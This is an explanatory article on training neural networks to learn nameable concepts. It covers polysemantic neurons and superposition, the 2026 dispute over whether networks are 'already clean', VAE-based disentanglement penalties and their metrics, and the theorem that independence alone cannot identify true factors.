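# Training neural networks to learn concepts that people can name

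## What it means to learn a nameable concept from raw data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which are set during training so that the function performs a task. An image classifier, for example, takes in pixels and outputs a label such as "northern cardinal". In between, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, many of which don't match anything people have a word for. Concept learning is the attempt to train networks whose intermediate numbers stand for properties that people can name, so that someone can see how the network arrived at an answer, check it, and perhaps correct it. It draws on representation learning, which studies how networks turn raw data into useful internal numbers, and on interpretability, which studies how people can understand what a network computes.

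### A bird classifier that works from pixels

Suppose the task is to tell 200 species of bird apart in photographs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels reaches the network as 150,528 numbers (three brightness values for each pixel), none of which means anything about birds on its own. The first part of the network, the encoder, turns them into a much shorter list of, say, 512 numbers, called the latents. A last layer turns the latents into a probability for each species. In symbols, z = f(x) and p = g(z), where x is the photograph, f the encoder, z the latents, g the last layer and p the probabilities.

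Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For classification, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct species, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Gradient descent computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight went up slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many batches of photographs. Training is end-to-end when these steps adjust every part of the network together, from raw pixels to final answer. Nobody gives the network a definition of a beak, and the encoder's weights change only because of their effect, through the last layer, on the species probabilities.

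A concept is a property of an input that a person can name and check. "Has a red beak" is a concept because two people can look at the same photograph and mostly agree on whether it applies. "Scores high on latent 317" doesn't count as a concept, at least until someone finds out what that latent responds to.

Three separate questions about concepts in a network are easily confused: which concepts it should use, how it detects each one, and whether it uses them for its answer. For a network that identifies bird species, beak colour and wing bars are obvious candidates, but a birdwatcher and a vet would list different concepts, and either list might lack something the task needs. A latent could match "red beak" on nearly every training photograph by responding to red anywhere near the head, then fail on a bird holding a red berry. Even if the latent detected red beaks perfectly, the last layer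 could give it a weight near zero and identify the species from the water or branches in the background. High accuracy in detecting a concept is therefore no evidence that the answer depends on it. Testing this requires changing the latent while holding the others fixed and checking whether the species probabilities change.

Much interpretability research looks for concepts in a network that has already been trained, without changing its weights. A researcher collects the photographs that most strongly activate a given unit, or fits a second model to the network's activations, and proposes a name. This does not reduce the classifier's accuracy, but the name is a guess, because the network was not trained to represent nameable concepts, and it may describe only part of what the unit does. The choice of unit also matters. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness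 and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, the most important single neurons gave less complete explanations than the most important principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), and that people in a user study found the neurons less interpretable.

The alternative is to change the training to produce readable units. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model, only a few neurons per layer can be active at once, and most neurons end up with one meaning each. The resulting network is different from the one ordinary training would produce, and may be worse.

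### What a penalty costs

The usual means of altering the training is a regulariser: a term added to the training loss, or a constraint on the network, that favours some solutions over others that fit the data as well. In its additive form,

L = L_task + λΩ

Here L_task is the ordinary loss on species, Ω is a penalty that grows as the latents depart from some desired form, and λ is a number that the researcher picks before training to set how much Ω counts relative to L_task.

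Suppose training could end in either of two settings of the weights. Solution A has a task loss of 0.30 and a penalty of 2, and solution B has a task loss of 0.20 and a penalty of 5. B is the better classifier. By the logarithm above, it typically gives the correct species a probability of about 0.82, against 0.74 for A. But A has the tidier latents, by whatever standard Ω measures. At λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.30 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.50 for A and 0.20 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.70 for B, so training favors A and the penalty reduces accuracy. At λ = 0.02 the totals are 0.34 and 0.30, so training favors B. The totals are equal at λ = 1/30, or about 0.033, because the penalties differ by 3 and the task losses differ by 0.10.

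A lower penalty need not mean a higher task loss. If a third solution had a task loss of 0.20 and a penalty of 2, it would beat both of the others at any positive λ. Only training networks and measuring them can show whether such solutions exist for real photographs. Ω is also a formula, and no formula directly measures whether a person can name something. Training may lower Ω from 5 to 2 and leave the latents just as hard to understand as before.

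### Why ordinary training leaves units hard to name

When λ is zero, only the task loss remains, and many different sets of latents give exactly the same task loss. For example, suppose one latent, r, measures how red the beak is and another, h, measures how hooked it is. If u = r + h and v = r − h replace them, the last layer can still recover r = (u + v)/2 and h = (u − v)/2 by absorbing those sums into its weights, so every species probability stays the same. But u rises for both red beaks and hooked beaks, so a person who looks through the photographs that activate it will probably be puzzled.

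*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) traces hard-to-read neurons (single units in a network's layers) to this freedom to change the basis, the set of axes along which a layer's numbers lie. The nonlinear functions between layers remove part of the freedom because they act on each neuron separately. This encourages meaning to settle in single neurons, though not completely. The same paper describes two neurons from the next-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. Neuron 1929 responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars, and neuron 1506 to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. A neuron or latent that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic.

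The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account, gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts, among them "dog", "apple" and "heart", each as a different combination of activations. If the five concepts are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, with "apple" between "dog" and "heart", the next layer can read each concept by measuring how far the activations point in its direction. When only "dog" is active, "dog" reads 1 and its neighbour "apple" reads 0.31, which is a tolerable error. When "dog" and "heart" are both active, each reads only 0.19 while "apple" reads 0.62, so the network in effect detects an apple that isn't there.

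Superposition therefore helps only when features rarely occur together. If two concepts each appear independently in one photograph in a hundred, they appear together in one in ten thousand, and a network with too few neurons may perform better by representing both and making an occasional mistake than by leaving one out. The drawback is much greater for anyone trying to interpret the neurons, because each one now helps represent several concepts. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives superposition as a reason to distrust explanations of single neurons for this reason.

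However, superposition is only one hypothesis about the cause of observed polysemanticity. The latents u and v above are polysemantic without superposition, since two units represent two features in perpendicular directions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case and two others, in which the network represents features nonlinearly or composes its representation without distinct features. The cause matters in practice because one can look for better axes if the axes are only rotated, but no choice of axes gives every feature its own if there are more features than neurons.

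### The dispute over "already clean" networks

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped produce. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, while rounded shapes suppress it. The original example of superposition was a circuit in the same network in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Superposition would require later neurons to recover the car feature from that combination, and Cammarata reports that none do.

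He explains most of what remains by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect new things during training, each similar to the last. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Almost no neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed readable, which he attributes to faults in the architecture. After ordinary improvements to it, with the same model size and training data, he counts 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons as easily interpretable.

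The figures that drew the most attention concern the language model Qwen3-32B. In what Cammarata calls preliminary audits, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and some 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron that goes positive for one thing and negative for something quite different counts as two clean poles. This makes the test easier to pass than one that counts whole neurons. As Cammarata acknowledges, the percentages also depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored and on what one regards as "one thing". His "Titanic" neuron, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period.

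In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, and several readers compared that figure with the new 90%. As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the older project studied GPT-2 XL with different tools and a different measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. That is still a very large change, and it is hard to say how much of it comes from better tools and how much from a more generous standard.

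Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too generous. IBTimes UK reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless may do something else in combination with others.

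Nanda has a point under the definition of a concept given above. "V-shaped outline" meets that definition because a person can name it and check for it in a new photograph. The "iy" neuron is more doubtful, because someone who knew only its name would not predict that it responds to "do it yourself". The neuron may have developed in an orderly way, but even a correct explanation of why a neuron has several meanings does not reduce them to one.

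*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, appeared on 10 November. It argues that neurons in language models are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. To test sparsity, Tigges and colleagues kept the most strongly active neurons on each token (a word or piece of a word), set the rest to zero, and measured how much the model's loss, or prediction error, rose. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that routes each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts", keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised loss by 2.9%. These details come from a critic, inneratom-ai (2026), who objects in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the sparsity figures cover a single model and leave one always-active expert untouched. Including that expert raises the share of active neurons kept from about 8% to about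 18%. The critic then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, while the count rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. These measurements don't test whether each neuron has a single meaning, and inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% claim. The neuron counts do matter for whether a person could follow how a large model reached an answer, even if every neuron had a good label.

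Other work from 2026 suggests that neurons are more useful for interpreting language models than researchers used to think. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those extracted with a second, specially trained network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output rather than at what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated, but its contribution is easy to state. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language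 Models* (2026) reports a more limited result, with groups of at most 128 neurons passing tests for both necessity and sufficiency, within at least one layer, on 10.3% of held-out prompts.

Superposition may also occur in only one part of a network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. She does not expect superposition in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would create too much interference.

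Even if Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron is readable, training on species labels would still determine which readable units the bird classifier contains. One neuron that he describes in a language model tracks the sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. That concept can more or less be named, but nobody would have listed it in advance, and an ornithologist who needs a unit for "has a red beak" might not find one. To influence what the units stand for, one has to change the training. A disentanglement penalty pushes each latent to track one factor of variation (a property, such as position or colour, that varies across the dataset) and ignore the others. A sparsity penalty pushes most activations or most weights to zero. A concept bottleneck makes the network predict named concepts first and then compute its answer from them.

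## Disentanglement penalties

Most disentanglement penalties work without concept labels. Researchers train a network to compress each image into a few latents and then rebuild the image from them, and they apply the penalty to the latents. If the images vary in a handful of separate ways, researchers hope each of those ways will get its own latent. Someone still has to inspect the latents afterwards and name them.

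### The variational autoencoder

Nearly all of these methods modify the variational autoencoder (VAE). Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the VAE in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* as an efficient way to train models that generate data, and were not aiming for readable latents.

A VAE has an encoder and a decoder, a second network that turns latents back into pixels. For each latent, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². The latent's value is then a random draw, z = μ + σε, where ε is noise from a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Because all the randomness sits in ε, gradient descent can still adjust μ and σ. The decoder rebuilds the image from the drawn values. The loss for an image x is

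L = −E[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the original pixels, and E is an average over random draws, so −E[log p(x|z)] is the reconstruction error. The encoder's Gaussian for this image is q(z|x), and p(z), the prior, is a standard Gaussian for every latent. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. For a single latent it comes to

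KL = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has zero penalty, but it is pure noise, so it gives the decoder no information. A latent with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.1 has a penalty of 2.93 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits). That precision lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than the penalty.

### Raising the price of information

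In 2017 Higgins and colleagues proposed β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1:

L = −E[log p(x|z)] + β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

At β = 4 the penalty for the latent above is 11.7 nats instead of 2.9, so training drops details that were barely worth encoding before, and reconstructions get blurrier. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) presents proofs that a larger β gives worse reconstruction and latents that are closer to independent for a given image.

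Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, illustrated the benefit with images of a blurry dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. A standard VAE spread the dot's position over four latents, and small changes to a latent sometimes made the dot jump or split in two. With β = 150, the network used two latents, and changing either one moved the dot smoothly.

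They then tested which information a network keeps when it can pass on very little. They used dSprites, a dataset of 737,280 black-and-white images, 64 pixels square, that cover every combination of 3 shapes (heart, oval and square), 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. They gave a simplified model the true factors, added adjustable noise to each, and slowly raised the total information that could pass through to the decoder. Below 5 nats, only position got through. Size was also getting through by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. The experiment shows the order in which the factors become worth encoding, but not that a β-VAE finds them, since the model received them as input. The order depends on how much each factor affects the pixels. If a reconstructed heart is a few pixels out of place, for example, most of its outline is wrong.

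The same arithmetic is a problem for the bird classifier. A red beak may fill one percent of a photograph. If a penalty limits information according to its effect on pixels, the network would presumably encode the colour of the sky and the position of the bird long before the beak.

Burgess and colleagues also proposed replacing the fixed β with a target for the KL term that rises during training, so that the network could add factors one at a time and still end with sharp reconstructions. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) argues that this hand-designed schedule is hard to control across datasets, and that finding the best fixed β is also impractical.

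### Penalising only the dependence between latents

β-VAE charges more for all information, whether or not it is tangled. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, found a more selective penalty by splitting the KL term. Let q(z) be the distribution of the latents over the whole dataset, and q(z_j) the distribution of latent j alone. Averaged over all images, the KL term equals

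I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(z_j)) + Σ KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j))

The KL term splits into three terms because it is the average of log[q(z|x)/p(z)], and that ratio is the product of q(z|x)/q(z), q(z)/∏q(z_j) and ∏q(z_j)/p(z). The logarithm of the product is the sum of the three logarithms.

I(x; z) is the mutual information between image and latents, which measures how much knowing the latents helps identify the input image. KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(z_j)) is the total correlation, which is zero only when the latents are statistically independent. If two latents each take the values 0 and 1 equally often and are always equal, each carries 1 bit but the pair also carries only 1 bit, so the total correlation is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The remaining sum measures how far each latent's distribution differs from the standard Gaussian.

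Raising β in a β-VAE increases the penalty on three terms: the mutual information between inputs and latents, the total correlation among latents, and each latent's divergence from its prior. Penalising mutual information removes information the decoder needs to reconstruct the input, and Chen and colleagues argue that β-VAE disentangles because it also penalises total correlation. Their β-TCVAE therefore applies β only to the total correlation and leaves the other two terms at weight 1. Removing the mutual-information penalty altogether barely changed their results, which supports their view that disentanglement depends on the weight on total correlation.

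Kim and Mnih (2018) independently arrived at the same idea in *Disentangling by Factorising*. Their FactorVAE adds γ times the total correlation to the ordinary VAE loss. That loss already includes the total correlation once, so FactorVAE with γ = 5 has the same objective as β-TCVAE with β = 6.

The two methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which depends on the whole dataset and is too slow to compute at every training step. Chen and colleagues estimate it from each batch of images using a weighted formula, which is biased but needs no extra network. Kim and Mnih take a batch of latent vectors and shuffle each latent separately across the batch, so a vector might combine the position latent of one image with the size latent of another. Shuffling destroys any dependence between latents. They then train a second network, the discriminator, to tell real vectors from shuffled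 ones. If it succeeds, the latents are dependent. Its output probabilities give an estimate of the total correlation, which the VAE is trained to reduce. The discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, but the true value still fell during training.

Neither method can rely on independence alone, because latents that are pure noise have zero total correlation but carry no information about the image. Kim and Mnih note this and therefore compare methods at equal reconstruction error.

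*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) introduced DIP-VAE, which penalises the covariance between each pair of latents, a measure of whether they rise and fall together, and pushes each latent's variance towards 1. DIP-VAE-I applies this penalty to the encoder's means, and DIP-VAE-II applies it to the latents after the noise is added. This takes less computation than penalising dependence directly, because a batch of images is enough to estimate covariance without a discriminator. But latents with zero covariance can still be dependent. If one latent is a standard Gaussian and another is its square, their covariance is zero even though the first determines the second. For dSprites, Kumar and colleagues added a penalty on third-order averages to DIP-VAE-II, which would penalise this particular case.

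### Why the latents line up with single factors

Independence alone doesn't guarantee that each latent captures one factor. Suppose beak redness r and beak hookedness h together follow a standard Gaussian. The latents u = r + h and v = r − h each mix the two factors, but they are only a rotation and rescaling of r and h. Rotation leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged and rescaling doesn't affect independence, so u and v are also independent, and the total correlation is zero for both pairs. This is a simple case of a general impossibility theorem about learning factors from independence alone. Yet β-VAEs often do put one factor in each latent, which independence doesn't explain.

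*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traces this to a shortcut in the encoder, which outputs one variance per latent and no covariances. The noise it adds is therefore independent across latents. Practitioners adopted this "diagonal" form because it makes the computation easy, but it also means that the noise can't rotate with the latents.

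Their example is a decoder that turns two latents, a and b, into the three outputs 4a + b, −3a + b and 5a − b. Noise in the latents then causes an expected squared error of 50σ_a² + 3σ_b², where 50 and 3 are the sums of the squared coefficients of a and b. For latents that carry information, the KL term in effect fixes the product σ_aσ_b. If that product is 1, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3) ≈ 24.5, which requires much less noise on a because a affects the outputs more. If the latents are rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the rotation, it can still produce the same outputs, but the error becomes 30.5σ_a² + 22.5σ_b², with a minimum of 52.4. Both latents now affect the outputs about equally, so putting more noise on one than the other no longer reduces the error much. If the encoder could output covariances, it could match its noise to any rotation, and the minimum would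 be about 23.2 for both versions, so neither would have an advantage.

Rolínek and colleagues prove that a simplified loss is lowest when the latents' effects on the output are perpendicular to one another. The simplification assumes that each latent is either very precise or almost pure noise. In their experiments, the simplified KL term stayed within 3% of the real one for at least 90% of training. They also trained a β-VAE whose encoder, unlike the usual one, outputs covariances. On dSprites, its average disentanglement score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder, while the ordinary β-VAE scored 0.33. The scores varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 0.15 for the β-VAE), but the drop is what the theory predicts.

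The explanation also suggests where the methods should fail. Like principal component analysis, a VAE of this kind sorts directions by how much they change the output. If two factors have perpendicular effects of equal size, the error is the same however their axes are rotated, so the explanation gives no reason for the VAE to separate them. A direction that changes the pixels a lot also may not match any concept that people can name.

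### Latents that can take only a few values

In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023), Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues dropped the KL term and restricted the latents directly. Each latent has its own short list of learned values, and the network rounds the encoder's output to the nearest one. Two latents with five values each can form 25 combinations from only ten learned numbers, so changing one number changes all five combinations that contain it. The decoder's task is therefore much simpler if each value means the same thing in every combination, such as "red wall" regardless of the shape in front of the wall.

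Rounding has no useful gradient, because a small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. Hsu and colleagues use a standard workaround, which is to ignore the rounding when computing gradients. They also apply unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler functions. They conjecture that the simplest function that maps an orderly set of latents to the images is close to the process that made the images. Their tests showed that quantisation and weight decay were both necessary. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) adds a total-correlation penalty to quantised latents, which can take only a limited set of values.

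### How researchers score disentanglement

Artificial datasets such as dSprites are useful because the true factors are known for every image. 3D Shapes, the other common test, has 480,000 colour images of an object in a room, with 4 shapes, 8 sizes, 15 orientations and 10 colours each for the floor, the wall and the object.

The simplest check is a latent traversal. A researcher encodes one image, gradually changes a single latent while holding the others fixed, and looks at the decoded images. If only the wall colour changes, "wall colour" is a plausible name for that latent. But a few traversals from one good run are weak evidence, and comparing methods requires traversals from many images and training runs, which take far too long to inspect.

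A model can get a perfect disentanglement score while ignoring a factor. Kim and Mnih trained a β-VAE that encoded horizontal position, vertical position and size but ignored rotation, and it scored 100% on the measure Higgins and colleagues introduced with β-VAE. That measure trains a classifier to identify which factor a set of images has in common, and the classifier could recognise rotation by elimination. In Kim and Mnih's replacement, one factor stays fixed while the rest vary, and the score measures how reliably the fixed factor can be identified from the latent that varies least.

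Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, the gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest amounts of information that individual latents hold about it, divided by the factor's entropy, the information needed to specify it completely. The MIG score is the average gap over all factors. For example, a factor with four equally common values has 2 bits of entropy. If the best latent holds 1.5 bits about it and the next best holds 0.3, the gap is (1.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.6. If both held 1.5 bits, the gap would be zero.

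The MIG doesn't penalize a latent for encoding several factors, which matters a great deal for naming. For example, a single latent could encode two independent factors, each with four equally likely values, by using 16 well-separated values for the 16 combinations, while all the other latents are noise. For each factor, the best latent holds 2 bits and the next holds none, so the MIG is a perfect 1 even though the latent is polysemantic. Hsu and colleagues call a representation compact when each factor is in one latent, and modular when each latent holds one factor. They classify the MIG as a measure of compactness only, but naming a latent requires modularity.

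The DCI scores of Eastwood and Williams (2018) measure these properties separately. To compute them, one trains a model to predict each factor from the latents and records how important each latent is to each prediction. Disentanglement (D) measures how unevenly one latent's importance is divided among the factors. It equals 1 minus the entropy of those shares, scaled so that an even split gives 0. With two factors, a latent whose importance splits 90 to 10 scores 0.53, while one that splits 50 to 50, like the latent with a perfect MIG, scores 0. Completeness (C) applies the same formula to one factor's shares among the latents. Informativeness (I) is how accurately the latents predict the factors. The results depend on the choice of predictor and its settings.

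### Results on synthetic images

On dSprites, Kim and Mnih reported a best average score over ten runs of about 0.82 for FactorVAE and 0.73 for β-VAE on their own measure, at about the same reconstruction error. Neither method reliably captured shape, the factor a person would probably name first. On 3D Shapes, the best runs of both methods scored a perfect 1.00 and their best average scores were similar, though FactorVAE's reconstruction error was about 1.5% lower. Over many runs, both had trouble separating shape from size.

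β-TCVAE had the highest median MIG in the comparisons by Chen and colleagues, but many of its runs still did poorly, and the only difference between them was the random starting point.

Kumar and colleagues give the clearest figures on the drawbacks of disentanglement. The scores below are for dSprites and use their SAP metric, which resembles the MIG but measures how well a single latent predicts a factor instead of how much information the latent holds about it.

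| Method | SAP score (higher is better) | Reconstruction error per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.042 | 0.0017 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 0.081 | 0.0032 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 | 0.550 | 0.0113 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.189 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE-II, weak penalty | 0.219 | 0.0023 |
| DIP-VAE-II, strong penalty | 0.525 | 0.0079 |

DIP-VAE-I scores more than four times as high as the plain VAE with almost no increase in reconstruction error. But every setting that scored above 0.5 had more than four times the VAE's error, and at β = 60 the reconstructions were hazy blobs. The ranking also depends on the measure. On the older measure from Higgins and colleagues, DIP-VAE-I beats β-VAE at β = 60 by 98.7 to 95.7, although Kumar and colleagues judged from the traversals that β-VAE had separated the factors better.

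Latent quantisation did best on modularity, the property that matters for naming. On 3D Shapes, the quantised autoencoder of Hsu and colleagues scored 0.99 out of 1, so almost every latent in use was informative about a single factor. Its compactness was lower than β-TCVAE's, 0.53 against 0.62, because several latents often encoded the same factor. For someone reading the latents, two that encode only wall colour are less of a problem than one that mixes wall colour with size.

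### Faces and other real images

The evidence is much weaker for photographs, where nobody knows the full list of true factors. The usual test set is CelebA, which contains 202,599 pictures of celebrities' faces. Chen and colleagues report that β-TCVAE learned 15 attributes from it without labels, including baldness, face width and skin colour. They identified these by looking at traversals, and their captions show that some latents mix attributes, such as "Mustache (shared with Glasses)" and "Smile (shared with Shadow)". Kim and Mnih also found sensible-looking factors in faces and chairs, but they caution that traversals reveal little about how robust a method is.

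CelebA has labels for some attributes, which Kumar and colleagues used to check how much nameable information the latents kept. For each attribute, they built a simple classifier from all the latents. With a plain VAE, the classifier was 70.2% accurate for wavy hair and 79.6% for heavy makeup. With a β-VAE with β = 8, the figures were 63.7% and 76.2%, and with DIP-VAE-I they were 71.5% and 81.5%. Accuracy for most other attributes hardly changed. So a heavier KL penalty can discard information about properties that people would want to name, as one would expect if it makes the model keep information according to its effect on the pixels. The test doesn't show whether any single latent represented wavy hair.

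More recent work has tried using stronger image generators. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement* (2024) observes that plain VAEs disentangle complex data poorly, and pairs a β-VAE with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The diffusion model replaces the hand-made schedule for gradually increasing how much information the latents carry.

Real properties are seldom independent, which is a problem for the penalty itself that a better generator would not fix. Kumar and colleagues give the example of beards and sex in face photographs. Similarly, birds with hooked beaks tend to have strong talons. Suppose that each of these two features appears in half of the photographs, and that 90% of the photographs show both or neither. Two latents that tracked the features perfectly would have a total correlation of 0.53 bits, so the penalty would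 push the network away from the correct answer. Chen and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem on artificial faces that varied only in pose, making some poses up to four times as common as others. β-TCVAE became less likely to separate the two directions in which the head turned, but it still did so more often than β-VAE. Kim and Mnih concede that their definition of disentanglement, which allows no correlation between factors, suits synthetic data better than most realistic datasets.

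## Why independence alone cannot pick out the right factors

Synthetic datasets avoid the problem of correlated factors, because whoever generates the images can vary each factor separately. But even there, independence isn't enough to identify the right latents, because for any set of independent factors, infinitely many other sets of latents mix those factors together yet are just as independent and produce exactly the same images.

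### The rotation argument

Take beak redness r and hookedness h again, as independent standard Gaussians, and let a decoder g turn the pair z = (r, h) into a photograph. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives:

u = (r + h)/√2 and v = (h − r)/√2

As before, u and v each mix the two factors but are independent standard Gaussians. Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (Var(h) − Var(r))/2 = 0, which implies independence because they are jointly Gaussian. Any rotation R of any number of independent standard Gaussian latents also produces independent standard Gaussians, because their joint density depends only on distance from the centre, which rotation doesn't change.

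The decoder g′(z′) = g(R⁻¹z′) first undoes the rotation R and then applies g. For every z, g′(Rz) = g(R⁻¹Rz) = g(z), so the two models generate the same photographs with the same probabilities. Their likelihoods are therefore equal on any dataset, and no test of independence can tell them apart.

A VAE's loss is only a bound on the likelihood, so the diagonal noise that Rolínek and colleagues studied can still favour some axes over others, though not necessarily the axes of the true factors.

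Non-Gaussian latents would solve the problem if the decoder were linear. Two independent latents spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, in which an extreme value of one new latent forces the other towards the middle, so the new latents are dependent. Independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method for separating mixed signals such as several voices in one room, uses this dependence to find the original axes. But a neural network's decoder is not linear and can bend the diamond back into a square, making the new latents independent even though they still mix the original ones.

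Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any two or more independent latents whose joint distribution has a density, infinitely many one-to-one functions leave that distribution unchanged while making every new latent depend on every old one. To construct such a function, they convert each latent to its percentile and then to the matching value of a standard Gaussian, rotate the resulting vector, and reverse the two conversions.

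With the evenly spread latents above, the pair (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) in Gaussian values, then (0.91, −0.91) after the 45-degree rotation, and finally (0.82, 0.18) back on the even scale. If the second latent drops to 0.1 while the first stays at 0.9, the result is (0.50, 0.03), so changing one old latent has changed both new ones.

Suppose that a method uses only images and finds perfectly disentangled latents for one generative model. By the theorem, a second model produces exactly the same images from latents that are completely entangled with the first model's. The method's latents can't be disentangled for both models, and the images don't show which model made them. So no method can be guaranteed to succeed from images alone for arbitrary generative models. A method may still succeed on real photographs if they have some structure it can exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude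 that success requires assumptions about the model, so that training favours a particular solution, and about the data, so that the favoured solution is the true one. Their proof covers only independent latents, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

### More than 12,000 training runs

The same paper tested how well the unstated assumptions in existing methods work. It compared six methods: β-VAE, its variant with a gradually rising information target, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE. It trained each method at six penalty strengths on seven datasets, using 50 seeds (numbers that fix a training run's random choices) per combination, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models used the same network architecture and ten latents.

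The penalties made the sampled latents less dependent on each other. But researchers usually use the encoder's means, without the added noise, as the representation, and the means generally became more dependent on each other as the penalty got stronger. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, whose penalty applies to the means.

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, leaving 41% to the random seed. By these figures, the seed mattered slightly more than the method. A lucky run at a poor setting often beat an unlucky run at a good one. No method was consistently best, although some might have done better at penalty strengths other than the six the team fixed in advance.

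One cannot reduce the effect of this variation by training fifty models and keeping the best unless the true factors are known, because all the disentanglement scores require them. Locatello and colleagues looked for substitutes that need no labels, including reconstruction error, the KL term and total correlation, but none correlated reliably with the scores. They also tried choosing a method and strength on a labelled dataset and reusing them. When only the seed changed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. On a different dataset the figure was 59.3%, and with a different score as well it was 54.9%, little better than chance.

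Attempts to reproduce β-VAE show the same instability. Higgins and colleagues reported 99.2% on their own measure for dSprites, leaving out shape. *β-VAE Reproducibility* (Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 89.1% without shape, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points, and 74.5% with it. Principal component analysis, which involves no neural network, averaged 89.0% without shape. A newer convolutional network often came close to the published figure. Fil and colleagues suggest that part of the gap arose because Higgins and colleagues had discarded the worst half of their runs, which would be hard to identify without labels.

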